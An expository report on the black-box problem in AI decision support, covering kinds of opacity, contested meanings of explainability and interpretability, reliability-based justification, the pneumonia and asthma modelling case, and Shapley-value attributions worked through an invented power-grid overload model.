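# The black-box problem in AI decision support: explaining, interpreting and acting on models that people cannot read

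## What makes a model a black box, and what it is to explain, interpret and act on it

In artificial intelligence, a model is a black box if a person can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. People use the term most often for decision support systems, which give a person a score, warning, ranking or recommendation and leave the decision to them. Courts, insurers, chemical plants and armed forces all use such systems. Many now rely on machine learning, in which a computer works out a model from past cases instead of following rules written by an engineer. The person who receives the advice may know how often the model has been right but have no way to tell why it gave a particular result.

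### How a model learns, and why its parameters explain nothing

We will use an invented example throughout. A power company wants a warning when one of its lines is likely to overload in the next hour. For each past hour, it knows whether the line overloaded and has a record of three yes/no facts: whether the wind was high (W), whether demand was high (D), and whether the parallel line, which normally shares the load, was out for maintenance (M).

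Suppose the company chooses a small neural network, which is a set of simple arithmetical units arranged in layers. Each unit in the middle layer multiplies every input by a number of its own, adds up the results together with one further number, and passes the sum through a fixed curve. A last unit treats the results of the middle units in the same way, and its curve squeezes the answer into the range between 0 and 1. With "yes" written as 1 and "no" as 0, each middle unit computes

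h = f(a·W + b·D + c·M + d)

and the last unit computes the probability

p = g(v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + v₁₀h₁₀ + u).

The model's parameters are u, the ten v's, and a separate set of a, b, c and d for each of the ten middle units, which makes 51 in total.

The parameters start out random, so the first predictions are worthless. The training program runs the data from past hours through the network, measures how far the predictions are from what happened, and calculates whether raising or lowering each parameter slightly would shrink the error. It moves each parameter a little in the better direction and repeats the process many thousands of times, until the error stops falling. Because this procedure only requires the 51 parameters to predict well together, no parameter has to correspond to anything an engineer has a name for. If someone swaps two middle units along with their weights, the printout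 changes but every prediction stays the same.

So a printout of the parameters is complete but nearly useless. It might show that the weight between demand and the fourth unit is 0.83, but a reader can't infer from this whether high demand makes an overload more likely. That also depends on what the last unit does with the fourth unit's result and on what the other nine units are doing. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a similar difficulty. A computer that followed every molecule in a glass of water would produce "a mountain of computer tape", with no obvious way to find the temperature or the turbulence in it.

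What the operator would like to have is this:

| Conditions in the coming hour | Probability of overload | Alarm (sounds at 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 0.02 | No |
| W | 0.05 | No |
| D | 0.06 | No |
| M | 0.10 | No |
| W + D | 0.15 | No |
| W + M | 0.31 | Yes |
| D + M | 0.20 | No |
| W + D + M | 0.62 | Yes |

The table describes the same model as the 51 parameters, but anyone can read the table. The alarm sounds exactly when high wind coincides with maintenance, regardless of demand. Demand still doubles the probability, from 0.31 to 0.62. The table also shows that no single figure can describe wind's effect, because high wind adds 3 percentage points to the probability in an otherwise quiet hour, 21 when the parallel line is out, and 42 when the line is out and demand is high.

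A table listing a model's output for every combination of three yes/no inputs has eight rows. Each further input doubles the number of rows, so thirty inputs would need more than a billion. Rudin (2018) reports in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again, takes more than 130 factors. Even if every factor were a yes or no, the table would have more than 10³⁹ rows. People therefore need ways to learn something true about a real model without listing its output for every possible input.

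### Where the opacity comes from

A model is a black box when it is opaque. Jenna Burrell's much-cited 2016 paper, *How the machine "thinks"*, distinguishes three sources of opacity. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) lists them as corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and scale and complexity. The distinction is useful because a remedy for one does not help with the others.

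COMPAS is the standard example of secrecy, because its maker keeps the model private. Doboszewski and Elder note that, judging by its documentation, the model does not seem too complicated to follow, and Rudin reports that three simple rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest as well as COMPAS does. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, calls this "shallow opacity". A bank that turns down a credit card application and says only that the system has decided could find out the reasons if it wished. Disclosure helps, whether through a contract, a law or an auditor sworn to confidentiality. Rudin doubts that companies will volunteer it, since a firm that charges for each prediction could lose its profits to a rule that fits on a card, and sees policy as the only way around this.

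A model can also be a black box because its reader lacks training. Even if a company publishes its full formula, a reader who never learned what a regression coefficient is won't understand it. That reader needs teaching, a description suited to what they know, or help from a colleague who understands the formula. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards agency's guidance on managing AI risk, recommends descriptions that fit the user's role, knowledge and skill. Experts need them too. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) observe in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that a developer may be unable to follow a model's computation, a scientist may find no link between the model and what the field already knows, and an ordinary user may find no common-sense account of it.

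Publishing a model or teaching people how it works does little when the model is too complex to follow. Wood and Rebera (2026) point out in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that people with all the necessary training may still be unable to examine a large model because it has so many weights and connections. Developers may also retrain the model every few weeks or months, replacing the old version before any review is finished. One can respond by building a simpler model, extracting a partial explanation of the complex one, or testing whether its outputs are reliable without looking inside it. Doboszewski and Elder defend the last option for astronomers who turn sparse radio signals into images of black holes. They would trust machine learning there only where other methods provide independent checks on the result, and they see little need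 for explainable models where such checks exist. That condition is demanding for a grid operator with an hour to decide, who will often have no second method to consult.

A model can also be opaque for more than one reason at once. The power company may have bought a large network from a supplier that refuses to disclose it. A court order for the parameters would end the secrecy, but the network would still be too large for people to understand. A general demand for "transparency" can therefore be met in full without helping anyone. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, a post on a philosophy blog, sensibly concludes that policy should address the source of the opacity in each case.

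The same post says that Burrell never defines opacity, and that the kind due to complexity is a variant of Humphreys's older idea about computer simulations. For Humphreys, a process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all the elements of the process that bear on whether to believe its result. It is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Humphreys argues that most simulations are opaque in this stronger sense because they run through so many steps so quickly that no group of people could reproduce them.

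Under this definition, a model is a black box to a particular person at a particular time. That person needs to know only the relevant elements, and people can disagree about which those are. Humphreys notes that one mathematician may count a step in a proof as part of the justification while another finds it too trivial to mention. Müller prefers a later version by Juan Durán and Nico Formanek, in which a process is opaque to people who cannot access and survey the steps of its *justification*. This version suits decision support well because it focuses on the reasons a person can give rather than on the machinery. Müller says that people currently want the humans who use an AI system to be able to explain the decisions they based on it. An operator who knows how the overload model did in tests, and in what conditions it failed, may be better able to do that than one who has the printout.

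Researchers still disagree about how much opacity is essential. Wood and Rebera distinguish opacity in practice from opacity in principle and hold that virtually all systems trained on large datasets have both. Their claim about opacity in practice is easy to accept, but their claim about opacity in principle is harder to accept because one of their grounds is that the mathematics behind a system may not be known yet. On Humphreys' definition, that is opacity at a particular time, which later work could remove.

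### The complaint of Kott, Linkov and colleagues

Knowing why a model is opaque does not tell us what its user still needs to know. Researchers from the US Army and the University of Massachusetts break the user's problem into parts in *Cybertrust*, a short article in the magazine *IEEE Computer* (Kott, Galaitsi and colleagues, 2020). They write that "it is unclear how to explain, interpret, or act upon AI's conclusions", because the underlying algorithm and its parameters are hard to decipher. In one of their examples, a computer network is under attack and a decision engine recommends disabling an application on a compromised machine. This may well stop the intruder, but it may also endanger a mission that needs the application, if the designers never made the mission part of the problem. The operator could have a full account of how the engine detected the intrusion and still not know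 about this risk.

Kott and colleagues define explainability as the extent to which someone can put an algorithm's internal mechanics into human terms. Interpretability, in their account, concerns what an output means for a particular decision or mission. A user can work this out by changing the inputs and watching the output, without understanding the computation in between. An actionable system gives its user a level of confidence and enough information to trust the course of action it suggests, and for this they turn to decision analysis and its weighted scores. They want designers to work on interpretability and actionability rather than treat explanation as the goal.

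One argument against demanding explanations is that doing so can remove what makes a model useful. Some game-playing programs beat human rivals because they depart from known human strategies. If a model's decisions must be explained in terms that people recognise, its designers have reason to avoid anything people would not recognise, and the model ends up with the same values and limits as human decisions. Kott and colleagues add that explanation may not increase trust. Some processes are too complex for people to understand, extra information may be irrelevant to the decision, and explaining a counterintuitive step can leave the operator as doubtful as before.

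The article reports no experiment, and its argument does not fully support its conclusion. The argument has some force against a rule that allows only models a person can follow from end to end, because that rule restricts what designers may build (although Rudin denies that the restriction usually reduces accuracy). But a rule that requires an explanation *after* training does not change the model's parameters or predictions. The explanation may be false or shallow, but the model gets weaker only if people then reject every output whose explanation they dislike. Games are also an unusually favorable example, because players soon see whether a strange move in chess or Go wins, whereas an operator who cuts power to customers on a strange recommendation may never learn whether the line would have failed.

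Kott and colleagues also conclude that operators must still understand enough about the system's decisions and assumptions to anticipate how well its recommendations will suit the problem.

### Rival meanings of "interpretable"

Broniatowski (2021) also distinguishes explanation from interpretation in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for NIST that draws on experimental psychology. The example is a car's "check engine" light. The explanation is that the car's internal program detected irregularities in the fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver needs to take the car to a mechanic. Explanations in this sense mostly suit technicians, who can use them to repair the system, while an interpretation includes no more detail than the decision requires. NIST's 2023 guidance, which the agency is now revising, defines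 the two terms in nearly the same way.

Rudin uses the terms differently, calling a model interpretable if its designer has constrained its form so that it is useful to someone or obeys what is known about its subject. A short list of rules is an example. An "explanation", for Rudin, is a separate model that imitates a black box after the fact, and Rudin thinks the word overstates what such a model does. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), which Rudin co-authored, also reserves "interpretable" for models that are readable by design. Afroogh and colleagues do the same, and they nearly reverse NIST's definitions. In their glossary, *interpretation* aims to find out how a model works inside, and *explanation* aims to make its decisions understandable to end users.

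ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025) acknowledges "a certain terminological inconsistency" and uses "explainability" as an umbrella term. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, reports that some researchers insist on distinguishing explainability from interpretability, while others use the words interchangeably. Moshkovitz and colleagues examined 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024 and found that only 11% formally defined their goal. This figure is approximate because a language model did the counting, and its answers matched the researchers' own in 88% of a sample of 25.

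The confusion can cost money. If the power company's contract says that the overload model "must be interpretable", a supplier who follows Rudin will deliver a short set of rules, while one who follows NIST may deliver a large network with a screen that shows the operator what a score of 0.31 means for the next hour. Both could claim to have met the contract.

In this report, *explaining* an output means saying what in the model or its input produced it, and *interpreting* an output means working out what it means for the decision. *Acting on* an output means choosing what to do given the output, its reliability and the consequences of error. The report calls Rudin's interpretable model a *readable model*, which is one simple enough for a person to follow in full, like the table of eight rows.

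Suppose the alarm sounds at 0.31 in an hour with high wind, ordinary demand and the parallel line out for maintenance. The explanation is that wind and maintenance together raised the probability past 0.25, which neither would have done alone. Interpretation begins with what 0.31 means. If the model's probabilities are sound, about three in ten such hours end in an overload. That is serious if the line feeds a hospital with no other supply, and much less so if power can reach everyone by another route. The operator then has to act, perhaps by calling the maintenance crew back, shifting power elsewhere or waiting ten minutes. Even a perfect explanation of the 0.31 would not be enough to decide among these. Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that in practice people often generate explanations and discard them without doing anything differently. Of the 34 researchers and practitioners they surveyed,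 38.2% named fitting explanations into a workflow as a difficulty.

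## Deciding whether an unexplained model may be used

Before anyone acts on a model's advice, someone has to decide whether to use the model. Suppose a supplier offers the power company a large neural network that predicts overloads well, but nobody can explain how. The company can accept the network based on its test results, or it can insist on a model that its engineers can read. Regulators make similar choices on behalf of many buyers. By September 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared 1,016 AI devices for clinical use, according to *Trust in AI-assisted health systems and AI's trust in humans*.

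### The case for relying on tests

The best-known argument for accepting an opaque model comes from medicine. Doctors gave patients aspirin for pain for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium to stabilise mood without being sure why it helps. *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, a systematic review, reports that some scholars cite such cases to argue that opaque AI is not so different from ordinary medicine, so doctors may not need to explain its inner workings. Explanations can also do harm when people trust them more than tests. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies because of a plausible theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was wrong.

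The analogy with drug approval is good, but following it requires more evidence than many suppliers provide. A drug trial gives the drug to some patients and not to others, then compares how they fare. An equivalent trial of the overload model would give its warnings to some control rooms and not to others, then compare the power cuts. A supplier who reports only that the model predicted most past overloads has provided weaker evidence. Regulators also approve a drug for a particular condition, and its molecule stays the same afterwards, whereas a supplier may retrain a model every month.

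Philosophers have developed the general idea into a theory called computational reliabilism. It builds on Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, one that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman uses the example of an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine means tomorrow's will probably be good too, while a good cup from an unreliable machine is luck. In *Grounds for trust* (2019), Durán and Formanek apply this view to computer simulations. They argue that researchers may believe a simulation's results if it gives trustworthy results most of the time, even though nobody can inspect all its steps. Unlike Goldman, they also expect researchers to give reasons for thinking that their methods of checking are reliable.

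Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence for reliability:

- verification and validation: checking that the program correctly solves its equations, and comparing its results with measurements of the world;
- robustness analysis: checking whether models that make different simplifications agree on a result;
- the history of successes and failures with the same methods;
- expert knowledge, which they consider rather weak on its own because it can be idiosyncratic.

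They wrote this list for simulations, which usually start from known equations. The overload network has no grid equations to check its program against, so the power company would have to rely more on validation and the network's record.

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning. The evidence now includes technical performance, the use of established scientific knowledge, and the verdict of the wider community after debate and replication. Durán holds that good performance is necessary but not sufficient, citing a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to identify criminals from their faces. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs, and the network reached an AUC of 0.954. This means it had a 95.4% chance of ranking a randomly chosen person from the "criminal" group above a randomly chosen person from the other group, compared with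 50% for guessing. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that the original result did not come from memorising the photographs. Durán still considers the network unreliable, because it has no connection to what researchers know about crime, and because what counts as a crime depends on law and society.

Computational reliabilism is therefore stricter than accepting any model that works. It is also harder to apply. Durán admits that the indicators can conflict but does not say how to weigh them, so a buyer cannot use the theory to decide when a model has an excellent test score and an expert doubts it.

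A model can also be reliable in one setting but not in another. Durán cites Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. When hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried it, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the judgment of local clinicians. *Ethical Implications of the Use of Language Analysis Technologies* describes a 2018 study of a model for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays. The model did very well at first, but its performance fell sharply on outside data. It had learned to recognise a particular X-ray machine, which an intensive care unit used mostly for high-risk patients. Further tests at the same hospital would not have revealed this problem.

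This is the main weakness of relying on past tests. A good record is evidence about new conditions only if they resemble the old ones in the respects the model depends on, and with a black box nobody knows what those are. The buyer can test again in each new setting, or use the model only where people can check its results by other means, as Doboszewski and Elder recommend for astronomy. Afroogh and colleagues want experts in each field to verify predictions against real outcomes and certify the systems that pass. They separate trust, which depends partly on understanding, from reliance, which needs only consistent performance that people can verify. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) argues that reliability gives a user "defeasible reasons" to take an output into consideration, meaning reasons that other evidence can outweigh.

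Comparing reliability is also no simple way to settle a disagreement between a person and a model. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) points out that which of them is right more often can depend on the level at which they are compared. For example, the overload model might be more reliable than the average operator but less reliable than the most experienced one, and beat both only in winter.

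### The charge of a double standard

Defenders of opaque models also argue that people explain their own decisions badly. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), by John Zerilli and colleagues, reviews evidence that human decisions are often far from transparent. An applicant's clothes may sway a loan officer, who later gives different reasons without meaning to deceive. We accept a few sentences of explanation from such people without asking what happened in their brains. Zerilli and colleagues think a model's explanations should be like the reasons people give each other. They worry that regulators who insist on inspecting a model's internal workings will prevent better models from being used.

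In three experiments, Bonezzi and colleagues (2022) found that people demand more transparency from algorithms than from human decision-makers. The researchers think this is because people wrongly believe they understand how other people decide, according to Young's (2022) summary for the British Psychological Society.

Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* opposes an argument with two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and the second is that, if so, it is a mistake to want opaque AI to be more transparent. Both are open to doubt. Against the first, a supervisor can ask an operator what they saw before cutting the power. The answer may be partly a rationalisation, but the supervisor can check it against the logs and colleagues' memories. Against the second, one might think that people should explain themselves better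 too. Müller observes that we already set extremely high standards of justification for people in legal and safety-critical work.

There are also reasons to treat models differently from people. An operator's bad habit affects one control room, while a flaw in a popular model affects every company that bought it, perhaps on the same day. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh defend a double standard and describe two kinds of situations that call for it. The charge of unfairness is convincing against a regulator who would accept a one-sentence explanation from a person but demand an account of every calculation from a model, but much less so against one who wants to know which facts the model took into account.

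### What a justification requires

Müller thinks that people worry about opacity because they expect others to justify their decisions. A customer who asks why the bank refused a credit card wants to know whether the bank had good reasons, and a list of causes may not answer that. Kara, writing for an institute at the Technical University of Munich, argues that people who cannot find out how a system reached an output cannot meaningfully contest it. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* similarly argues that holding someone to account involves questioning the logic of a decision as well as receiving information about it. In some places, people have a legal right to an explanation.

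Müller describes two kinds of opacity besides shallow opacity, where the bank could give its reasons but chooses not to. Under standard opacity, even the system's own analysts do not know how it reached its output. Deep opacity concerns what a set of data might reveal in future, when someone analyses it with new methods or combines it with other data, and has nothing to do with how complicated the network is. No expert can know in advance what the data will reveal. If the power company trains its network on household meter readings, it can measure how well the network predicts overloads, but it cannot promise customers that the readings will never reveal when they were away from home. Müller concludes that customers cannot give properly informed consent to such uses. Making the network easier to read would not solve this problem, so the remedy is to collect less identifiable data, for instance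 by using totals for whole districts or by adding random noise.

The duty to justify a decision does not rule out every black box, because a justification can rest on tests. A doctor can justify prescribing lithium by pointing to trials. An operator who cut power to a district could say that 62 of the 200 earlier hours with similar model scores ended in an overload, which is a better reason than many that people give.

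But it is mainly a reason for acting on such scores in general. A customer may reply that the wind had already dropped that evening, and the operator can't answer without knowing whether the model had up-to-date information about the wind. Rudin describes the same problem with COMPAS scores, which are used in court. The scores leave out how serious the current crime is, so judges are supposed to combine the two. Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. If they could read the model, they would see that the seriousness of the crime was missing.

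### The pneumonia model that got asthma wrong

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a case that tests both sides of the argument. In the mid-1990s, a large research project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that high-risk patients could be admitted to hospital and the others treated as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. A less accurate method produced rules that people could read, one of which was that patients with asthma had a *lower* risk of dying.

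Pneumonia patients with asthma really did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. But the records showed how patients fared with the care they had received, while the project needed to predict how they would fare without it. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 11% of all pneumonia patients die, and that 5% of those with asthma die with intensive care but 25% would die at home. A model trained on the hospital's records will predict a 5% risk of death for patients with asthma. If the hospital uses the model to decide whom to send home, it will send home patients with asthma, without the intensive care that made their risk look low.

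Ordinary testing, which usually means checking a model's predictions against records set aside from training, would have missed the problem. Caruana and colleagues trained their models on 9,847 patients and tested them on another 4,352, but the patients with asthma in the test set had also received the usual intensive care, so a model scored better by calling them low-risk. The most accurate of the five models in the 2015 comparison contained the asthma error. Close monitoring after the model was introduced might have exposed the mistake, but only after patients had died. An experiment that sent some patients with asthma home at random would also have exposed it, but it would have been unethical.

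The 1990s researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned, as the rules had, that asthma lowered the risk. They knew of ways to fix this, such as retraining the networks without the asthma patients. But they worried about errors they had not thought of. For example, pregnant women might also have received more aggressive treatment, and the networks might have learned that pregnancy was protective. The researchers instead chose logistic regression, which multiplies each fact about a patient by a weight and adds up the results. The regression model had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but they could see the weight and change it.

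Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to these records with a more flexible kind of readable model called a GA²M. It calculates a score by adding up separate terms:

score = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

β₀ is a starting value, and each fⱼ is a curve that converts one fact, such as age, into points. Each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of facts. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)) turns the score into a probability. A patient with a 10% risk has a score of about −2.2, and one more point raises the risk to about 23%. Because the model only adds its terms, a doctor can inspect each curve separately and redraw or delete any that look wrong.

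The new model showed the asthma pattern again. It also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk, probably for similar reasons. The 1990s team had not recognised these problems, even though it had readable models. The curve for heart rate revealed that 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of 0, which meant that it was normal or that nobody had measured it.

The original model was arguably correct but used to answer the wrong question. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, agrees that it is correct for actuarial use, such as an insurer's forecast of deaths under normal care, and needs repair only before doctors use it to choose treatments. Someone could also have found the asthma problem without a readable model, by asking doctors how they treat such patients or by changing "no asthma" to "asthma" in a neural network's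 input. But they would have had to think of asthma first, and the records contained 46 facts about each patient, which make 1,035 possible pairs. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, asks what other bad patterns the rules had missed. A readable model makes this search much easier, though someone with medical knowledge must still recognize that a pattern is dangerous.

### How much accuracy readable models give up

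*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey that Rudin co-wrote, repeats her earlier proposal that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision that deeply affects lives unless they can prove that no readable model is about as accurate. Rudin and her colleagues expect that such a rule would almost eliminate black boxes from these decisions. Some researchers already limit themselves to readable models. *Predictability and stability testing to assess clinical decision instrument performance* describes rules for assessing children with torso injuries, for which researchers considered only rule-based models with fewer than ten steps so that staff could use them in real time.

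Rudin's proposal is too strict if taken literally, because nobody can test every possible readable model to prove that none is good enough. A regulator could instead require a serious attempt to build a readable model, with a black box as the benchmark. Rudin accepts this use of black boxes. The rule's drawback is any accuracy lost by using the readable model, which varies with the type of data.

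The loss is often small for tables, in which each column already means something. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, from records that included cable accounts from the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. The team gained more by reading its models, discovering errors in the data and correcting them, and its most accurate models in the end were simple ones. Caruana and colleagues report these AUCs for their pneumonia patients and for a larger set of records on whether patients returned to hospital within 30 days:

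| Method | Pneumonia deaths | Return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| GAM (a GA²M without the pairs) | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GA²M | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| LogitBoost | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Random forests | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |

The last two methods combine many decision trees and are too complicated to read. The GA²M beat both on pneumonia and practically tied with LogitBoost on returns to hospital. The table leaves out the neural networks of the 1990s, but the paper reports that they scored about 0.02 above logistic regression on the same pneumonia patients, roughly level with the GA²M.

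Even on tabular data, though, a very simple model can lose a lot of accuracy. On a different set of pneumonia records, the neural networks scored 0.86 and logistic regression only 0.77. And the GA²M for predicting hospital readmission had 4,456 terms. A doctor could look at the largest terms for one patient, as Caruana and colleagues do for three, but nobody could follow the whole model, so it is not readable in the sense used in this report.

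Readable models are at a greater disadvantage with images, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning has brought major gains there, but says designers can build some forms of readability into a network without losing accuracy. Users can then see part of how the network works, which is useful but much less than they could see from a short list of rules.

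Whether a readable model can match a black box on text depends on the task. A GA²M did as well as a black box on hospital readmission records that included summaries of doctors' notes. But both models received the same prepared columns, so the comparison does not show how much a model might gain by reading the notes themselves. For open-ended tasks such as summarising a document, no readable model comes close to a large language model, so Rudin's rule would mean leaving those tasks to people.

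Other researchers are also divided. *Interpretable (not just posthoc-explainable) medical claims modeling for discharge placement*, which deals with insurance records, calls it a myth that black boxes perform better. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* argues that readable methods cannot adequately model many real problems, and cites an argument that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best results on average. Both could be right about their own data. The figures above are also fairly old, and a buyer would do better to compare black-box and readable models on its own records than to rely on either generalisation.

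When a readable model is less accurate than a black box, choosing it can lead to avoidable deaths, and some authors have called the preference for readable models in medicine a "lethal prejudice". In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) reply that clinicians may prefer a readable system to a more accurate black box. This gives designers a reason to build a readable one, because a more accurate model doesn't help patients if doctors ignore it. The argument doesn't apply where doctors are willing to use the black box.

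Readable models can also be harder to interpret than they seem. *No silver bullet* shows that the reasons a person finds by inspecting a decision tree may include many irrelevant facts. Suppose the power company has a tree that asks first about demand, then about wind, then about maintenance. An operator who follows it to an alarm might report that demand was high, the wind was high and the parallel line was out, even though the alarm would have sounded at normal demand too. The paper's remedy is to have a computer work out which facts were needed, which it can do very efficiently for decision trees.

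### Why many models fit the same data

Readable models often perform about as well as black boxes because the data rarely determine a single best model. Eleven years of hourly records contain fewer than 100,000 hours, so with thirty yes/no inputs they cover less than one combination in 10,000. Two models can give the same predictions for every recorded hour but different predictions for many combinations that have never occurred.

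Inputs also overlap. Suppose the power company records whether the parallel line is out and whether a maintenance crew is on site, and the two have almost always gone together. A model that uses the crew record will be about as accurate as one that uses the line record. But if a storm brings down the parallel line when no crew is nearby, only the model that uses the line record will sound the alarm.

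Chance also makes the comparison less certain. If the pneumonia test set had the same death rate as the full dataset, it contained about 470 deaths. By a standard formula, random variation in which patients ended up in the test set could easily move each AUC by 0.01, and the best and worst methods in the table are only 0.014 apart. The differences between methods are somewhat more certain than this suggests, because all five were tested on the same patients, but a small difference is still weak evidence that one method is better.

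This helps Rudin's case, since having more models with nearly the same accuracy makes it more likely that one is readable. It also weakens the case for relying on tests alone, because past data cannot show whether the model that uses the crew or the one that uses the line will predict better in the storm. An engineer who can read both models will see at once that it is the one that uses the line, because crews don't overload power lines.

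### What to ask, and in what order

A buyer should begin with the questions that can rule a model out, since a good answer to a later question cannot make up for a bad answer to an earlier one. For the power company, they would be:

1. What will operators do differently because of the model, and do the records show what happens when they do it? If operators have always rerouted power in dangerous hours, the records will contain few overloads in those hours and the model will call them safe, just as it did with asthma. More testing on the same records will not help.
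2. Is the model opaque only because the supplier keeps it secret? If so, the company should make disclosure a condition of the contract, while it can still buy from someone else.
3. How well does the best readable model do on the same records? The company should decide beforehand how many extra missed overloads or false alarms it would accept in exchange for a model that its engineers can check.
4. If the black box is better by more than that, has anyone tested it on this grid, in every season, and compared decisions made with and without it?
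5. What reasons will the company owe to customers who lose power, and can it give them from test results alone?
6. What would make the company stop using the model, and whose job is it to notice?

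## Explaining one output and checking that the explanation is true

Suppose the power company has installed its neural network, and the alarm sounds during an hour of high wind and high demand, while the parallel line is out for maintenance. The network's output is 0.62, and the operator wants to know why.

An analyst can look for an answer without reading the 51 parameters. They save the exact record the network received and choose a comparison, such as an hour with none of the three conditions. They then run altered copies of the record through the network, summarise how the output changes, and test the summary on copies they haven't used yet. The methods below differ mainly in which copies they use and how they summarise the results, although some also use the parameters to save time. We can check each explanation against this whole network because we already know its output for all eight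 combinations, but with a real black box people can check only a sample.

### Shapley values

One popular kind of explanation is an attribution, which gives each input a share of the responsibility for the output. These shares are hard to assign because an input's effect depends on the other inputs. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) compares inputs to employees whose company's profit depends on who comes to work. The difference in profit with and without one employee is that person's contribution, but it changes with who else is there. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, therefore averages each person's contribution over every order in which the employees could arrive, one at a time.

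For n inputs, the share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, and |S| is the number of inputs in the set. v(S) is the output when only the conditions in S are present. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With three inputs, it is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when S contains one input and 1/3 when it contains two. Wind's share is therefore

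⅓(0.05 − 0.02) + ⅙(0.15 − 0.06) + ⅙(0.31 − 0.10) + ⅓(0.62 − 0.20) = 0.20

Writing out all six orders gives the same result:

| Order of arrival | Wind adds | Demand adds | Maintenance adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind, demand, maintenance | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| Wind, maintenance, demand | 0.03 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Demand, wind, maintenance | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.47 |
| Demand, maintenance, wind | 0.42 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
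| Maintenance, wind, demand | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Maintenance, demand, wind | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

The three shares add up to 0.60, the difference between 0.62 for this hour and 0.02 for an hour with none of the conditions.

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) grouped several earlier uses of this idea under the name SHAP. They proved that among attributions that add up in this way, only the Shapley value has three properties: the shares account for the whole output, an absent input gets nothing, and an input's share never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every combination.

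An exact calculation needs the model's output for every subset of the inputs, so for models with many inputs, software usually samples some of the orders or uses another approximation. The resulting shares are estimates and may differ slightly between runs.

### What the baseline does

The analyst could instead add each condition on its own to a quiet hour. Wind then adds 0.03, demand 0.04 and maintenance 0.08, so demand now ranks above wind. Both rankings are correct. The single additions show which condition matters most in an otherwise quiet hour, and they total only 0.15. The Shapley values divide up the whole 0.60 in an hour when all three conditions occurred together. Most of wind's share comes from its combination with the other two conditions, which the single additions leave out.

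Shapley values also depend on the baseline, which is what the analyst compares the hour with. Suppose the parallel line is out all summer, and the operator wants to know why this hour is worse than an ordinary summer hour. The baseline output is now 0.10, and only wind and demand differ between the two hours. Wind gets 0.315, demand 0.205 and maintenance 0. With the previous baseline, maintenance had the largest value, even though the network and the hour were the same.

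| What the analyst measures | Wind | Demand | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding one condition to a quiet hour | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Shapley values, compared with a quiet hour | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Shapley values, compared with an hour of maintenance only | 0.315 | 0.205 | 0 |
| Removing one condition from this hour | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.47 |

A quiet hour is at least a baseline that could occur. Many real inputs have no natural "none", so programmers often use zero, whatever zero means in the data. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model that adds up points for height, weight and gender. Against a baseline of zeros, being male gets a share of 0 if the data code men as 0, and −10 if the data code men as 1, although the predictions are identical.

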